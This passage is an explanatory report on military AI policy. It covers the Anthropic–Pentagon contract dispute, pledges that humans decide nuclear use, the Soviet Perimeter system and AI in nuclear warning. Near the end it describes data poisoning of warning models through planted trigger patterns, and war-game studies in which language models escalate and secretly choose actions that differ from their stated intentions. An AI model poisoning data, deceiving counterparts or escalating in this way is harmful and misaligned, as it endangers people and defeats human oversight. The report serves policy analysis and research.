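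The count overstates support for the exclusions, because a group can defend a company's right to refuse a contract without sharing the company's view of weapons. In October, 17 former national security officials asked for a rehearing and warned that the ruling would discourage safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They had served under both parties, though the best-known signatories, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Democratic presidents. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that Thayer's institute opposed a rehearing and used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI to argue against the company.

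Lawyers who advise contractors were more concerned with the precedent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted that the government could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms conflict with military needs.

Campaigners for a treaty have reasons to distrust both parties. The department does not want to rule out uses in advance, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in negotiation. A company can also change its terms under new management or commercial pressure. Neither of Anthropic's remaining exclusions covers software that proposes targets for hurried approval, the practice at the centre of the allegations about Gaza.

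### Other suppliers and Congress

OpenAI made a new agreement with the department soon after the break with Anthropic. It said in principles published on 8 July that its contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

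The wording of these limits goes further than Anthropic's. If they bind the department as written, it accepted from OpenAI the kind of limits it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But they may be narrower in practice. A model that identifies targets for a drone steered by other software might not "direct" the weapon, and a contract could define each term by reference to existing law. OpenAI's summary leaves this unclear. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

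The terms that Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Hegseth announced plans to put xAI's model, Grok, on classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* interprets this as a shift in decision-making authority. Under the January strategy, new contracts with either company should contain the "any lawful use" clause.

The older statute gave Congress a formal role in the designation by requiring Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more. Legislation could address much of what both sides argue, since elected representatives would set the limits and could close the gaps that worried Anthropic. OpenAI says it supports a law on the highest-risk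 military uses.

### What the records revealed about policy

Directive 3000.09 did not show whether Pentagon officials wanted the option of using general-purpose commercial models in autonomous weapons. In the negotiations, they said they had no plans to do so but refused to rule it out in a contract. They had worked with that exclusion for about two years, and the court record contains no sign that it obstructed an operation.

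According to the records, the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The public does not know what score a model must reach, or whether any of the tests involve choosing a target.

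## The pledge that humans decide on nuclear use

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon refused to accept contract terms ruling out uses of AI that it said it had no plans for. On nuclear weapons, however, the American government has been committed since 2022 to keeping people in the process that leads to their use. Britain, France, China and India have made similar statements. Some governments have addressed only the decision itself, not the warning data and prepared options a leader relies on beforehand or the officers and equipment that carry out the order afterwards.

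### A sentence in the 2022 review

The idea came to the White House from the National Security Commission on AI, which was set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its final report in 2021, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *Nukes and AI* gives two former officials' accounts of the pledge. One of them, Chris McGuire, was working at the White House in mid-2021 when he suggested stating that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Defense Department officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" By his account, the sentence slipped into the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy, almost because those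 officials had bigger disputes to settle.

The review promises to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". The promise appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation. Unusually, it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, says that Britain and France adopted their versions after the American one. The joint paper was published first, however, appearing in the summer, while the administration released its unclassified review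 with the American version in October. The three governments repeated the pledge at the UN in October 2025, so the American commitment has survived the change of president.

Congress added a narrower provision in the defence authorisation law of December 2024. The provision makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions", but it carries no penalty. Democratic and Republican members had introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

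### Before, during and after the decision

The texts are easiest to compare by stage:

| Text | Informing the decision | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US defence law, 2024 | No specific human role | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
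| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| India, 2026 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |

Suppose a model monitoring satellite data issues an alert of 20 approaching missiles, and the alert reaches a president without any officer examining it. The president then decides whether to retaliate. This would satisfy the wording Biden and Xi used, because a person made the decision. Under the 2022 wording, somebody would also have to be involved in producing or checking the alert if the government considers it "critical", a word none of the texts defines.

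Even the broader wording does not forbid the use of AI. McGuire says people often misstate the American position as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout nuclear command, especially in warning and detection, as long as the president keeps the decision to use the weapons. The pledge therefore requires humans to make that decision but does not limit how much software governments add around them.

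### How the Chinese text came about

According to Vaddi, the United States spent about two years trying to get a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report, noted that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

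The circumstances of the pledge make it more impressive than its wording does. China had long resisted nuclear talks with Washington. Official discussions had briefly resumed and then stalled, and the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. China was also expanding its arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030.

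Vaddi describes the text as simpler and less expansive than the American one, and he would not call it an agreement. In his experience of dealing with China on arms control, getting the same sentence into both sides' accounts of a meeting counts as a win. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a step in 2024, call the Chinese commitment "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains (Scharre and Depp, 2026).

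The pledge's main weakness is that it says nothing about informing a decision. It is not publicly known whether China refused such wording or the United States accepted a weaker text to get an agreement. China has a practical reason to be wary of the wording, because a promise covering every critical action would prompt questions about its warning and communication systems, about which it discloses almost nothing. A promise covering only the decision gives outsiders little to ask about.

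### The nine nuclear-armed states

The next table counts statements governments made alone or jointly with another government. It leaves out endorsements of the Seoul summit's text, which many states signed together.

| State | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Explicit pledge, including critical actions before and after the decision | 2022 review and joint paper |
| United Kingdom | Explicit pledge, same scope | 2022 joint paper |
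| France | Explicit pledge, same scope | 2022 joint paper |
| China | Partial: the decision only | 2024 affirmation with the United States |
| India | Partial: the decision only | Statement at the UN, October 2026 |
| Russia | No pledge about AI | Published doctrine reserves the decision to the president |
| Pakistan | No known pledge | – |
| Israel | No known pledge | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
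| North Korea | No known pledge | A 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike in one case |

In the newest statement, on 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He went on to "espouse the principle" that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times (2026) also reports that India is prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement. Tewari was more modest on AI, endorsing a principle for all countries without describing how India's own forces would apply it.

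Israel could hardly make a detailed promise about weapons it does not admit to having. North Korea's published policy appears to conflict with the pledge. Its law of September 2022 gives the country's leader full authority over nuclear weapons, but requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI. It may describe standing orders to officers, in which case people would still carry out the launch.

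Under Russia's doctrine, the president decides on nuclear use, but this rule was not written to limit the role of machines. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, states that Russia has made no pledge like those of the United States, China, Britain and France.

### Perimeter

Russia also inherited the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders. It worked in stages:

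1. Somebody in authority switched the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
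5. The officer could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because its last step still involved a person. They also distinguish its fixed rules from machine learning. The system would not count as AI as RSIS uses the term.

Perimeter shows that a promise about "the decision" may exclude very little. An officer in the bunker would decide whether to launch, so a government could claim that the system kept nuclear use under human control. But the machine would first establish whether an attack had taken place and whether the leaders were dead, and its findings would determine when a junior officer received the power to launch. Perimeter is harder to reconcile with the 2022 wording, because those two findings are plainly critical to informing the officer's decision.

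Perimeter also had a defensible purpose. Former Soviet officers who knew the system, such as Valery Yarynich, later explained that leaders who trusted it to retaliate could wait after a doubtful warning. Without it, they might have felt they had to launch before any missiles arrived.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that Perimeter may still be active in some form. The commander of Russia's missile forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what it does now, or whether its engineers have added newer software.

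### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. Their September summit led to an agreement to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, with the details left for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help one side explain an accident to the other, but it doesn't limit what either side may automate.

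Shortly before the November meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a more ambitious arrangement on AI in nuclear arsenals. It cited unnamed sources, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site that relayed the report. One source said the talks concentrated on subjects where the three might agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups were also considering a joint statement against nuclear war.

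The declaration that the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued on 19 November reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in 1985. It also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither the full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) nor the White House version in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026) mentions AI.

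The dialogue has no timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." If the sources were right about the talks, Russia came close to making its first commitment on AI and nuclear command, and the three governments have not explained why it was dropped.

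Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is the main source for what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. Besides the remarks already quoted, he told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would presumably cover a nuclear strike, but being "involved" is a weaker requirement than controlling the decision. Xinhua's account of Xi's words had no nuclear reference.

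The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how it would be monitored. The sentence from Lima remains the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons because both governments put it in writing.

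### Proposals from Brookings and Fudan

Some experts from the two countries want to go further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in September 2026, before the summit. Both belong to a track-two dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, summarises what each proposed.

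Sisson argues that only a human should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Her rule would still allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command.

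Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. They would also protect energy, finance and health care. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, he warns, both governments could otherwise use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. This criticism applies to the 2024 text, in which the two presidents affirmed "human control" without defining it.

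War games give some support to a rule against attacking nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, put military officers, officials and academics from several countries in a simulated crisis. Many of the players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. If people readily choose to attack, requiring a human order would prevent only accidental attacks.

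Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might treat the response as an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A call could establish that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation.

Existing hotlines give reason to doubt that a new one for AI incidents would work. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A new line would be useful only if the officers who answer it are allowed to speak within minutes, which depends more on Xi than on the equipment.

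Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on soon afterwards resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, though the governments had been preparing AI talks anyway. His definition and his red lines have no official counterpart.

### The case for an American dead hand

Not everyone accepts that humans should always decide on nuclear use. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in *War on the Rocks*, that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

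They were concerned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten a president's warning time, perhaps to less than it takes to detect the attack, reach the president, discuss the options and transmit an order. An enemy that believed it could destroy the command system first might be tempted to try. In their view, an automated system would detect the attack and direct the response, following choices the president had made in advance, so a first strike could never prevent retaliation.

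Lowther and McGiffin could say that their system moves the human decision to a calmer time. A president who has just been woken and has five minutes and only one recommended option may exercise less judgment than one who spent a month deciding how to respond to each kind of attack. But nobody can foresee every circumstance, and the system would apply that earlier decision to whatever the sensors reported, including a false alarm.

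Soviet computers produced a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when they reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was an error and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists several objections to automating decisions on nuclear use, including the lack of real attacks to train on. It also warns that hackers might trigger or disable an automated system, and that machines can act too quickly for anyone to correct them, as trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

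Small risks would also add up over time. If an automated system had a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years would be nearly 5 per cent. The annual figure is hypothetical, but nobody has a method for showing that the real one would be lower.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams wrote in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability in many ways, but they still insisted on a human in the loop for targeting and use. They thought only accountable people could make the moral judgment involved.

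The strongest reply is that the problem of time is real but can be solved without automation. Deterrence requires the enemy to expect retaliation, which need not be immediate. American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they can wait while surviving leaders establish what happened. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend strengthening forces that can survive a first strike, because states that fear losing their leaders in such a strike have the strongest motive to automate. A president can also delegate authority to other people, as several did from Eisenhower to Reagan for certain circumstances, although this raises the risk that an officer uses the weapons without good reason.

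Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are useful only if an order reaches them, and that the command system is what they fear losing. They could also answer that AI might make submarines easier to track, a possibility ChinaTalk's guests discussed, which would remove the safest reason for waiting. For now, however, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would require running a launch machine every day to guard against an attack that existing forces already make very dangerous to attempt.

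### An experiment on automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could use it to get its way in a war of conquest. The theory comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other can still swerve. A leader's threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the launch to a computer might make the threat believable in the same way.

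They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. He kept control of the launch in some of these, while in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In the AI versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on.

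The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. All of them read the vague warning, and about half then read each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and used milder wording, which left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

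The table shows the effect of automating an explicit nuclear threat, compared with leaving it under Putin's control.

| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | Support for intervening with missiles or aircraft | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent | Over 13 points higher |
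| About 1,060 citizens | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely whether Putin or the machine controlled the launch (38.5 and 39.1 per cent on average), yet fewer of them were willing to defy the automated threat. The gap was nine percentage points, or about ten people in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

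Making the threat explicit had more effect than automating it. On a seven-point scale of opposition to intervening, the MPs' responses shifted by 0.56 points between the vague warning and the automated threat. An explicit threat under Putin's control accounted for 0.39 points of that shift. Among the 800 citizens, an explicit threat, automated or not, raised the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 per cent.

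The design also gave automation a considerable advantage, because participants were told as fact that the system was real and active, whereas a leader in a real crisis would have to convince a sceptical enemy of this. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the advantage, call the effects "meaningful but modest", and advise NATO countries never to build such a system.

A threat can also provoke the other side. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump. The next day Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Trump did not back down, though a remark on social media is not a test of the theory.

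The experiment still suggests a possible reason for wanting a computer to decide, which puzzled officials in 2021. If automation offers even a little leverage, a state losing a conventional war has a reason to try it or to pretend that it has. For at least some governments, promising not to automate therefore means giving up that leverage.

### Why nobody can check the pledge

Arms-control treaties have mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors can count, such as missiles and silos. A command centre looks the same from outside whether or not its software requires a human decision. An inspector would need to examine the code, the communications links and the procedures to find out. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow this, because an enemy could use the same information to disable or deceive the system.

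Access would not settle the matter either, because programmers could change the software the day after an inspection. Inspectors would also have to judge whether the people in the system had real control, since an officer who has two minutes and sees only a machine's conclusion can do little. The United States and China have not agreed on what control means, so inspectors would have no common standard to apply.

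Vaddi says that putting the statements into practice would require each country to understand how the other is integrating AI into its armed forces, which both keep secret. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a ban on automated launch to be extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to verify. Spies and intercepted communications might reveal a violation, but the government that learned of it might be unable to publish the evidence without losing its source.

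The difficulty is greatest for systems meant for defence. A state that only wants to be sure of retaliating can keep an automated launch system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter for years. To frighten others with the system, it would have to tell them about it and so break its pledge openly.

Governments have made similar promises before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, although neither could verify that the other had done so, and both could restore the old targets within minutes. Such a promise can still influence the people who design and run the systems. An engineer who is told to remove the human decision from a system can point to the policy and ask who authorised the change.

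Schwartz and Horowitz therefore want nuclear-armed states to sign a binding agreement against automated launch and write it into their domestic law, even without verification. They think states would face greater consequences for breaking a formal commitment. Domestic law would help most where somebody outside the chain of command can ask whether officials are obeying it. Congressional committees can demand classified briefings on American command systems, but no institution in China or Russia is as independent of the leaders who would order a launch.

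## AI in nuclear warning, planning and advice

Officials who promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons often want AI to help with the warning, assessment and planning that precede the decision, because it could make that work faster and more thorough. Many outside experts consider this more dangerous than an automated launch, because whoever or whatever supplies the facts and options can influence the decision.

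### From sensor to order

A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that or less. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile several minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Officers at warning centres judge whether the signals mean an attack, and a conference call connects the president with commanders who describe the options. If the president orders a launch, the command system sends a coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

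The table shows where AI appears in this sequence in the United States, based on public evidence. It excludes rule-based software.

| Function | What happens | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watching foreign nuclear forces | Analysts follow launchers, submarines and bombers before any attack | In use |
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Satellites and radars report, and officers decide whether the signal is real | Former officials advocate it; no confirmed use of a trained model |
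| Planning | Staff prepare targets and options | Planned through shared command networks |
| Advising the president | Commanders explain the threat and the options | Only discussed |
| Deciding | The president chooses | Excluded by the American pledge |
| Sending orders and managing forces | Communications links carry the order, and crews keep weapons ready | Work under way on cyber defence |

For planning, the relevant project is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the project's strategy has three parts, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI would mainly be used in the second, to sort incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and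 communications (NC3). A model bought for a conventional headquarters could therefore affect what a nuclear commander sees, even if nobody decided to put AI into nuclear command.

### The official case

General Anthony Cotton most often made the official case for using AI in this work. Until 2025 he led US Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear forces. He told a conference in Omaha in 2024 that AI would improve the command's decisions but must never make them, and he told Congress much the same the next year. He argued that sensors produce more data than staff can read, and that faster sorting by software should give leaders more time to think.

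In a hypothetical attack, a submarine's missile will arrive in 15 minutes. Officers need six minutes to detect and assess it, and sending a launch order and carrying it out takes five, which leaves the president four minutes to decide. If software halves the time needed for detection and assessment, the president has seven minutes. For a missile that takes 30 minutes, the same saving extends the decision time from 19 minutes to 22. The saving is proportionally larger when the missile arrives sooner, but officers then also have less opportunity to check the software.

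Cyber defence is the least disputed use. A program that learns the normal traffic on a network can detect an intruder sooner than a person could, and a false alarm usually wastes only an engineer's time. The risk rises if the program can act by itself, because cutting a suspicious link during a crisis might also block an order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the same technology can help an adversary undermine cyber defences and threaten command systems.

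Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggested that AI might do the most good in peacetime or early in a crisis, by preventing a misunderstanding. He argued that once a president has five minutes to choose a war plan, the situation is already terrible, whether the advice comes from a person or an AI. This is more a case for using AI in routine intelligence than in the final minutes of an attack.

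Other nuclear-armed states have revealed less. Britain and France joined the United States in 2025 in complaining that a UN draft neglected AI's benefits for nuclear command. The commander of Russia's missile forces has spoken of using AI-equipped robots to guard missile sites, which is unrelated to warning or launch. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards a policy of launching on warning, which would make the reliability of Chinese warning software much more important to everyone else.

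In Omaha, Cotton also acknowledged a problem that critics raise, calling for research into the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions and into unexpected behaviour by AI models. This suggests he may want AI in more than peripheral roles, since he would otherwise have less reason to ask for that research.

### How far integration has gone

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is already reaching the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations. These aim to stop an enemy's missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The chiefs of the US Army and Navy used the term in a 2014 memo on missile defence.

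The magazine's main example is Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client it has not named. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78 per cent) were correct. That score means little without a list of the predictions, because predictions such as that nothing will happen at a base tomorrow are easy to get right. Company officials also told Politico that their software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. If their account is right, it is a good example of the benefit Schneider had in mind.

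Scharre and Depp give a calmer assessment, writing that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They say some nuclear work continues, such as the cyber defence of NC3. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that nuclear uses were a low priority because nuclear officials already had delayed and expensive weapons programmes to worry about.

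The two accounts are compatible because Scharre and Depp describe nuclear operations, while the contracts in The New Republic concern prediction and intelligence that could feed into those operations. Scharre and Depp have the better evidence on the warning and command systems themselves. The Pentagon asked Congress in July 2025 for money to add new technology to NC3, but new technology is not necessarily AI. Low priority is only partly reassuring, because officials may examine a system less closely if they do not think of it as nuclear.

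Intelligence software can also be dangerous when it works well. The New Republic reports that Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warned in an article for the Arms Control Association against using AI to track other states' nuclear forces continuously. A government that fears an enemy can find all its launchers and submarines may fire before it loses them. A 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that an adversary's beliefs about such software can matter as much as what the software can do. Exaggerated advertising could therefore cause some of the same harm as a working system.

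### The alarm of 1983

In a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, satellites reported one American missile launch shortly after midnight, then four more. Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether the reports were real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as missile exhaust.

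A modern model might have prevented the alarm if its developers had trained it on enough examples of sunlight reflecting off clouds, but engineers usually recognise this kind of error only after it has happened. Petrov's best argument relied on his knowledge of why a country would start a war, which a program that sorts satellite readings lacks.

### Few examples and many alarms

Erin Dumbacher writes in a Foreign Affairs article, which Dnes.bg carried in Bulgarian, that engineers would probably use missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data to make up for the lack of real attacks to train on. Synthetic attacks are based on what their designers expect an attack to look like, so a model could perform perfectly on thousands of them and still misread a new missile, an unusual flight path or a reflection that nobody had thought of.

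Attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, none of them an attack, and classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly. It will still produce one false attack warning a year on average. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and the system never missed one, about 1,000 of every 1,001 attack warnings would be false.

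A thousand events a year is a plausible assumption. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had handled about 3,700 low-level alerts in 18 months. Roughly 150 were serious enough for officers to evaluate them as possible attacks.

At 1,000 events a year, the model could misclassify only one event in 100,000 if false warnings were to fall to one a century. Proving that it had reached this level would be even harder. Even if the model made no errors in testing, testers would need about 300,000 representative events, or 300 years of experience, to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was that low. Simulation could generate that many events in an afternoon, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulated events.

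Independent sensors make it much less likely that a false warning will be confirmed. If a satellite and a radar each gave a false warning for one event in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same event only once in a million. But a single model that combines the two streams might misinterpret both at once. Two models trained on the same data might also fail together, so officers could think they had two confirmations when they had only one.

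### Deliberate deception

An enemy could deliberately cause errors through data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a model learns from. For instance, the enemy could label a certain radar pattern as harmless, and the model would then work normally until that pattern appeared in an attack.

An adversary might be able to mislead a warning model without breaking into a computer. If the model learns from Russian missile tests, Russia could make every test share some feature that a wartime launch would lack, and the model might learn to rely on it. Engineers can defend against this by using varied data and testing the model on altered examples, but they would have to guess which features the adversary had chosen.

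Deepfakes, which are convincing fabricated images, videos or recordings, could mislead the officials who try to confirm a warning. Dumbacher notes that these officials may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. A fake speech could seem to corroborate a false alarm, or make a missile test look like the start of a war. She cites fabricated videos of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms in 2022 and of Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation in 2023. Neither started a crisis between nuclear powers, and journalists can usually expose such fakes, but in a missile attack officials would have only minutes to do so.

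### Trust and time

A human check protects against these errors only if the person is willing to overrule the software. Automation bias is a danger here, as it is in conventional targeting, but the newest evidence on soldiers is fairly encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. It suggests that training helps, but also warns that senior leaders' decisions about adopting AI create risks that no individual operator can correct.

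If an officer in a warning centre distrusts the computer and rejects a true warning, the country may lose its leaders or part of its nuclear forces before it can respond. If the officer passes on a false warning, the president may start a war. An officer may pass on a doubtful warning simply because someone more senior can still stop the process, and each official above may reason the same way.

Faster software helps in nuclear warning only if somebody uses the saved time for another check. Russian and American forces can launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive, and Dumbacher notes that American law does not require the president to consult anybody. American policy also allows the president to wait until the missiles hit. Waiting protects against a false alarm more than any gain in computing speed does, because the alarm is shown to be false when no missiles arrive. But if the attack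 is real, waiting risks the loss of weapons and commanders.

### Language models in war games

Unlike warning software, language models might be used in nuclear command to summarise intelligence, draft options or predict how an enemy would respond. Since about 2023, researchers have tested them by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each simulation began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and many of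 the simulations developed into arms races, though nuclear use was rare.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported far more nuclear use. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

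The models chose from 30 actions, scored from –95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

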